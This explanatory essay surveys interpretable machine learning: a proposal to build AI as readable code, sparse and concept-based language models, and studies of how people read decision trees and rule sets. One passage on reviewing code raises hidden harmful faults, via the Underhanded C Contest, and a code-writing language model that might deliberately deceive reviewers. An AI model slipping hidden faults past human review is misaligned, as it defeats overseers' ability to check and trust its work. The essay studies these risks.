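A program can improve greatly without becoming longer, as the chess program Stockfish did. Stockfish plays far better than any person, and until 2020 it used no deep learning. Its developers submitted improvements as pull requests, which an automatic system tested. According to Segerie and Gédéon, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1.0 and 10, while the code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With a lead of 780 Elo points, version 10 should score about 99 per cent in a match against version 1.0.

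But chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules fit on a page, and developers can test a change by having the program play many games. Stockfish also gets much of its strength from searching millions of positions, so someone who has read every line of its code still can't work out by hand why it chose a particular move. In 2020 its developers added a neural network to judge positions, and in 2023 they removed the handwritten evaluation.

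Eureka uses a language model to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour while it learns. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot learned a more elegant backflip from about 900 human judgements than from a reward function that researchers wrote by hand in two hours. Eureka's reward functions have since outperformed those of human experts, and they stay short as they improve. However, only the reward function is readable. The controller that learns from it is still a neural network, whereas Segerie and Gédéon want to write the whole agent as code.

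They also list systems built without deep learning, including the autopilot for the Moon landing, IBM's quiz-show program Watson and the face detectors in early digital cameras. Not all of these were written by hand. The best-known early face detector, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001, learned from labelled pictures which patterns of light and dark to look for. It shows that a program can use labels to select useful image features without a deep network. But the detector used about 6,000 patterns, so it doesn't show that the result is readable.

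### Whether general ability needs a large network

Nobody has matched neural networks at Go, or at recognising the photographs in ImageNet, by writing ordinary code. Whether this is a real limit or only a shortage of labour is an open question, which Segerie and Gédéon call "non-connectionism scalability". For example, it is not known whether plain code, or a hybrid with small networks, could beat AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for Go and chess) or GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019).

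They cite a forecast that the developer of a language model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of human work. They estimate that Google's code took 0.6 million years of work, by 30,000 engineers over 20 years. The comparison is relevant only if more work would solve the problem.

They also point out that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so some of what a network has learned can be separated from it. But a grandmaster already knows enough chess to apply a new concept, while a program would also need code for that background knowledge.

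### A flower recogniser made from parts

Segerie and Gédéon tried part of the plan on one ImageNet class, mostly daisies. They described the plant as a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the flower head as petals around a disk. They cut the photographs into segments with Segment Anything, a large neural network from Meta, and trained a small network to recognise each part. Two even smaller networks then combined the results.

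| Network | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Petal, disk, leaf and stem (one network each) | 960 each | about 90 each |
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85 |
| Whole flower, from flower head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76 |
| Ordinary network, from the whole picture | about 1,000 | 92 |

Half of the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The combined system made three times as many mistakes as the ordinary network, although its parts had almost four times as many parameters in total.

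When Segerie and Gédéon swapped the petal network for another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, accuracy did not noticeably fall. A reviewer could therefore replace one part without retraining the others, which is difficult in an ordinary network.

The recogniser needed much more than pictures labelled "daisy" or "not daisy". People supplied:

- the list of parts and how they fit together
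- the label of every segment, which the researchers sorted by hand because language models did it too unreliably (the training data included 2,000 petals, 579 flower heads and 300 disks)
- the segmentation network, which had itself learned partly from outlines drawn by people

This makes it weak evidence for learning from labels alone. The ordinary network needed only the class labels and did better. As with concept bottlenecks, a person can see how the parts combine but not how the system recognises a petal, because the part detectors are also neural networks. Segerie and Gédéon report no results for the main idea, the loop in which a language model repeatedly improves the code.

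### Hidden faults, size and the wrong concepts

Reviewers can miss faults even in readable code. A commenter on the post mentions the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code. Since the hidden fault often looks like an ordinary mistake, the commenter concludes that reviewers would have to rule out all bugs. Strict limits on what code is allowed might make this possible. For example, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires that a checking tool be able to confirm an upper limit on how many times each loop runs.

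Segerie and Gédéon rely mainly on testing and review. They cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. They assume for now that deliberate deception by the language model can be ignored. But tests find only the faults someone thought to test for, and reviewers might never read a mistake like the pneumonia project's asthma rule among a million lines of code.

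Even a system without hidden faults could be too large to understand. A general system needs a world model, a representation of how things in the world behave, and this may be huge even if every part is clear. In reply, Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these would take 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's macOS.

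The estimate suggests that people and language models could write such a system, but not that anyone could understand it. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than three years. Engineers can maintain macOS without reading all of it because they designed its parts to interact in limited ways. Everyday concepts are harder to separate. For example, what happens to a dropped cup depends on its material, its contents and the surface it lands on. Ten lines per concept may also be far too few, since the prototype's petal network had 960 parameters and was still wrong about a tenth of the time.

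A short loop in a program can compute parity, which would require an enormous decision tree, so the limits on small rules do not automatically apply to programs.

Requiring a system to use concepts that people recognise could also make it perform worse, if those are the wrong concepts for the task. The ordinary flower network could use any pattern that separated the two classes, including ones nobody would have thought to name. Designers can respond by letting the system keep some unnamed features, or by restricting its connections without choosing concepts in advance. Researchers have tried both in language models and measured some of the loss in performance.

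### Language models with few connections

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass information about each piece of text through many layers. Nearly all their weights are nonzero, so most units in one layer affect most units in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

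They then took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do it while all other units stayed fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string.

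A second circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. After reading the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because chips multiply full blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists this as a challenge. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and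 weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are clean.

Size is a problem here too. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and think such behaviour may have no simple description.

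A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a senseless task, predicting "when" as the next word if the name in the sentence was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she". Removing most of a model can evidently make the remaining parts do something new. The circuits are therefore closer to post-hoc explanations than to white-box models, although Drori attributes this to the extraction method, not to sparse training.

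In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short test for when the weight matters. They then checked the test on new text. They found a reliable description for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 per cent of those from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. One describable weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". The tests could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so they may have missed some interpretable weights. They also show only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

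### Cheaper models with less to read

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limit the input to one part of each layer to a few active features at a time, from a very large fixed set. Nobody decides in advance what the features mean. A model built this way with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to do about as well as an ordinary one trained on 3 billion. Each token also took about 1.2 times as long to process, so training took about eight times as long. For a smaller model, the factor was about 14.

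Editing these features changed the model's answers in fewer steps than editing features that a separate program had extracted from an ordinary model. But a language model described these features less accurately than the extracted ones. Mack and colleagues did not apply the same restriction to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, because doing so gave less interpretable results.

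The company Guide Labs used named concepts on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). A program labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with 33,000 concepts, and the layer can also represent unnamed features. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added and strengthen or suppress it.

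| Model | What a person can inspect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Single connections and small circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Mack and colleagues' models | Features entering one part of each layer | About 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | The last step, from concepts to output | Average benchmark score within about 10% of similar-sized models |

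The comparison models for Steerling-8B used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the 10 per cent does not come only from the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues claim that the layer carries a small penalty that is the same at every scale. However, their fitted curves oddly imply that, with unlimited computation, adding the layer would lower the best achievable loss of an ordinary next-token model from 1.86 to 1.19. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the large concept library handicaps their smallest models, which makes improvement with scale look faster than it is.

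In these three projects, the penalty for readability was smaller when less of the computation was open to inspection. Readers can see which concepts led Steerling-8B to produce a word, but the network that detects those concepts is as opaque as the one that classified whether a bird's bill was dagger-shaped.

### From small classifiers to general systems

Rule learning on tables gives *Constructability* little direct support. Those algorithms succeed where people have already chosen meaningful columns and there are few enough possible small models to search. A household robot has no such columns, and the number of possible programs for it is far too large to search. Segerie and Gédéon would use the knowledge already encoded in the language model to make up for both. Their plan therefore doesn't depend on learning from labels alone, so the weak results of rule learners on raw photographs do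 not refute it.

The flower recogniser supports one step of the argument, that people can train parts separately and replace them, but it lost a lot of accuracy. The weight-sparse models show that training can make some of a network's workings easier to follow. They are still networks, though, so they are not evidence that ordinary code would do the same job.

The claim that a general system could be written in plain code rests on an analogy with large software projects. Language models have become much better programmers since 2024, so the shortage of labour is now a weaker objection. But engineers can usually say what each part of an operating system should do and write a test for it, whereas nobody can list the steps by which a person recognises a face or follows a conversation. That is why researchers turned to learning from examples. A direct test of the claim would be to write a readable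 program that matches GPT-2, plant faults in it, and see whether reviewers find them.

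## Studies of whether people can understand and rely on learned rules

Reviewers' ability to find a planted fault depends on how well people read rule-based models. Researchers often count leaves, rules or conditions instead of testing how well people read the models. Some studies gave models to readers, and others used formal logic to check whether the prediction needs every condition a reader sees.

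### Tables, trees, rule sets and rule lists

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave inexperienced users credit-scoring models in different formats. One was the decision table, which has a row or column for each combination of conditions and shows the resulting class beside it. According to Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the users preferred the tables to the other formats and were more accurate with them. But a full table for ten yes/no features has 1,024 rows, so the result may not hold for larger models.

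In 2016 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared rule sets with rule lists. People were faster and more accurate at describing which cases a model would put in which class when they worked from a rule set. One would expect this, because a rule in a list depends on the rules before it. The researchers were proposing their own method for learning rule sets, so they had a reason to hope for this result.

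*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used models of credit-card data to predict two cases. They made the most mistakes with the rule list. The paper's own rule sets were one of the two types of model they used most accurately, and took less than half as long to use as RIPPER's rules. But each model came from a different learning program, so the models differed in size and content as well as in form. The survey can't show how much of the difficulty with the rule list came from the order of its rules.

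### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the rule sets themselves, in imitation of learned ones, and changing one property at a time. They invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For each alien, participants did one of three tasks:

- work out a recommendation from the rules
- check whether a given recommendation followed from the rules
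- decide whether a change to one fact about the alien would change the answer

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take very long breaks. The table gives the estimated extra time per correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Medical version (seconds) | Recipe version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
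| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "windy and cold, or snowing". Intermediate concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one version, which was the recipe version according to the paper's text but the medical version according to its table of results. Repetition had no significant effect in either version.

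People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept was defined once and then used by name than when the full combination appeared inside each rule, even though names should make rules easier to read. They had to look up the definition and then find the rules that used it. This is a reason for caution about designs that build a model from many named parts, such as *Constructability*. However, the alien concepts were new to everyone, and Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster.

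None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so harder rules mostly slowed people down. People took longer to answer what-if questions than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A reader who can apply a rule set may still struggle to predict how it would treat a slightly different case, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know.

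A tree's total size may matter less to comprehension than how much of it a reader needs. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) argue that equating comprehensibility with small size can produce models that are too simple to be accurate or comprehensible. In their survey, difficulty depended most on how deep in the tree a person had to look to answer the question. This fits Holte's experiments, in which most examples took short paths through C4.5's large trees.

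### Longer rules that people find more convincing

In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked users to judge models from several tree and rule learners, and found that people sometimes considered larger models more understandable. In the summary Fürnkranz quotes in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, they contradict themselves by describing the correlation between size and understandability as negative and then concluding that larger models are easier to understand. Lage and colleagues also interpret the finding as showing that larger models can be more interpretable.

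Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim measured how plausible people found single rules in a crowdsourcing study published in 2020. People found longer rules more plausible in two of the four subject areas, while length had no relation to plausibility in the other two.

Fürnkranz illustrates why with two rules for poisonous mushrooms. One has a single condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms. The short rule is enough to separate the classes, but the long one describes what the mushrooms look like. Most rule learners tend to produce short rules because they add conditions only to exclude examples of other classes.

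He also suggests that some of the preference comes from a known error of judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The longer description seems more likely because it fits Linda better.

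The comparison with rules is imperfect because an extra condition can make a rule more accurate, even though it can't make a description more probable. For example, "over 60 and a smoker" may well predict strokes better than "over 60". People who prefer the longer rule are mistaken only if the added condition doesn't improve the prediction, and they can't tell from the wording whether it does.

Familiarity also affects how people rate rules. In another study that Fürnkranz describes, users gave high ratings to the rule that a city which has hosted the Summer Olympics has a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule based on the number of records made and companies located in a city, although both rules separated the classes well. A learning algorithm would not favour the more familiar rule unless someone designed it to.

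Limiting a model's size therefore makes it quicker to read but does little to make its rules seem less arbitrary. Fürnkranz proposes that algorithms should also favour conditions that are related in meaning. This could lead people to accept false rules more readily, because a rule can be both familiar and wrong.

### Conditions that a prediction does not need

The café tree predicts "full" for a dry weekend day no warmer than 18 °C. The temperature condition is unnecessary here, because the tree also predicts "full" for a warmer dry weekend day, but a reader might conclude that the cool weather matters. Similarly, the path to "not full" for a dry, cool weekday includes the condition "dry", but the tree makes the same prediction for a wet, cool weekday. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain an unnecessary condition.

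Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give several ways to find such conditions. The simplest works like this for the dry, cool weekend path:

1. List the paths with a different prediction. Here they are "rain" and "dry, cool, weekday".
2. For each of them, note which features conflict with the path being explained. For "rain" the conflict is over rain, and for "dry, cool, weekday" it is over the day.
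3. Keep enough features to include at least one conflict with each of those paths, and drop any that are not needed for this. Rain and the day remain, and temperature drops out.

The result is "dry and the weekend", one of the two rules in the café's rule set.

Even the smallest correct decision tree can contain redundant conditions. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten warning signs is present. A tree tests the signs one at a time and can rule out the alarm only after all ten are found absent. Whatever the order, one path to the alarm therefore includes nine absent signs and one present sign, although the present sign alone is sufficient. A rule set needs only ten rules with one condition each.

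Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two programs and measured how many paths had unneeded conditions. The average was 32 per cent with Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial program for optimal trees, and 47 per cent with an older greedy program. In published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, which use exact search, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths had unneeded conditions, and one path with five conditions needed only two. The problem is also common in teaching examples, and *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds it in a textbook tree with just two tests and three paths.

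Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That definition is debatable, because a path with an extra condition is still a true and sufficient reason for the prediction, and anyone can still follow it. Extra conditions do harm when readers assume that every condition matters. A doctor may spend time on an irrelevant symptom, or an applicant may try to change something that makes no difference.

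Removing the unneeded conditions took less than a third of a second per tree on average with either program's trees. A person can verify the shortened reason by checking that it conflicts with every path to a different class. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard, but the quick method guarantees that no more conditions can be dropped from the reason it returns. A short reason still describes only this tree, and another tree with nearly the same accuracy may yield a different reason for the same person.

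### Rules that conflict

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked models from four standard toolkits for unneeded conditions and conflicts. A conflict occurs when two rules apply to the same example but predict different classes. The table covers the classification trees and rule sets for which the check finished within an hour.

| Toolkit | Models checked | Average number of paths or rules | Models with conditions made unnecessary by other rules | Pairs of rules for different classes that can conflict |
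|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (greedy trees) | 175 | 35 | 175 | none |
| IAI (optimal trees) | 177 | 17 | 135 | none |
| Orange (rule sets) | 115 | 175 | 13 | 50% |
| Boomer (weighted rules) | 164 | 97 | 20 | 99% |

In the trees that had redundant conditions, about a third of all conditions were redundant with scikit-learn and a tenth with IAI. Optimal trees therefore seem to reduce redundancy without eliminating it.

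Boomer's result is expected, because it builds a boosted ensemble that adds the weights of many rules meant to apply together. Orange's result is more troubling, because its rules look as if a person could use each one separately. Suppose one rule predicts a stroke for people over 60 and another predicts no stroke for non-smokers. Both apply to a 70-year-old non-smoker, so neither is a sufficient reason for the prediction, which depends on the tie-break.

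Siala and colleagues prove that, for rules made of simple feature values, a rule that cannot conflict with any other is by itself a sufficient reason for its prediction. If no rules in the set conflict and the rule has no unneeded conditions, that reason is also minimal, meaning nothing can be dropped from it. When rules do conflict, a person can't in general work out a minimal reason by hand.

The audit may exaggerate the practical problem because it counts two rules as conflicting if any conceivable example could satisfy both. The automatic checks excluded only contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. The audit would still count a conflict that requires an unrealistic combination of features, such as being ten years old and retired.

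Making the rules non-overlapping solves the problem but tends to lengthen them. Two rules are guaranteed never to apply together only if their conditions contradict each other on some feature, so the rule for non-smokers would also need the condition "60 or under". Every split in a tree creates such a contradiction, which is also how trees acquire unneeded conditions. Rule sets can avoid this trade-off by having rules for only one class, as in Rudin's imagined rules for refusing loans, because the rules then can't make conflicting predictions. But an accepted applicant gets no short reason, because acceptance means that none of the refusal rules applied.

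### Leaves with uneven accuracy

A path through a decision tree can be short and free of unneeded conditions and still end in a prediction that is often wrong. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, show a tree for the Florida defendants that predicts that people under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend. On new data, 40 per cent of them did not, so a judge who took that leaf as a rule about young defendants would often be wrong.

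A tree can be accurate overall and still have a leaf that is often wrong. On a dataset called pol, one leaf of a CART tree was right for only 57.1 per cent of the test examples that reached it, although the tree as a whole was much more accurate. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose judging a tree by its least accurate leaf. Their program searches for the tree whose worst leaf is most accurate on the training data, allowing at most four levels and requiring at least 50 examples in each leaf. On pol, it raised the worst leaf's test accuracy to 86.5 per cent. Across a standard collection of datasets, the average gain over CART was about seven percentage points.

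The small tree can be less accurate overall. To recover this accuracy, Nemecek and colleagues attach a separate XGBoost model to each leaf, which brings the system to within about one point of XGBoost alone. But the attached models agreed with the tree in only 62.3 per cent of cases on average. In the other cases, the system's prediction differs from the one the tree's path leads to, so the path cannot explain the result.

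Their measure also has a weakness, because merging leaves can improve a tree's score without changing any prediction. Suppose the worst leaf is right for 30 of 50 people, or 60 per cent, and a neighbouring leaf with the same prediction is right for 405 of 450. Merging them gives one leaf that is 87 per cent accurate. The tree scores better, but the reader can no longer see that the model does badly for the smaller group.

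A simpler response is to print each leaf's error rate on held-out data and the number of examples used to estimate it. The stroke rule list did something similar by giving a risk for each rule instead of a yes or no. The number of examples matters because small leaves give rough estimates. If a leaf classifies 30 of 50 test cases correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. When a leaf has a high error rate because the outcome is hard to predict for that group, rearranging the tree won't help, and the reader should see the uncertainty.

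### Tracing a prediction and judging it

Most of these user studies, like FICO's competition, tested whether people could work out what a model would predict. Someone can do this perfectly without knowing whether the prediction is right.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some people saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow its good estimates more closely than other people did. When the model badly overpriced an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected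 that the extra information had distracted them from the flat's odd features.

The models were weighted sums, so the result may not apply to rules, but it undermines the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it fails. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of decision support for doctors that found a related risk. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or absent ones reduced both.

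Judging a prediction may require information that the model lacks. Doctors in Texas, for example, overruled the seizure score, possibly because of heavy sedation. A study that measured only whether the doctors could calculate the score would have missed their decision to overrule it.

A rule can predict correctly without describing a cause. Suppose a lender's rule refuses applicants with fewer than two credit cards, and such people do default more often. An applicant who opens another card will pass the rule but may be no more likely to repay. The what-if questions in Lage and colleagues' experiments were only about how the model's answer would change, so they could not reveal a danger like the one posed by the pneumonia project's asthma rule. Researchers need an experiment, or reliable knowledge of how the recorded outcomes were produced, to learn what happens when someone acts on a rule.
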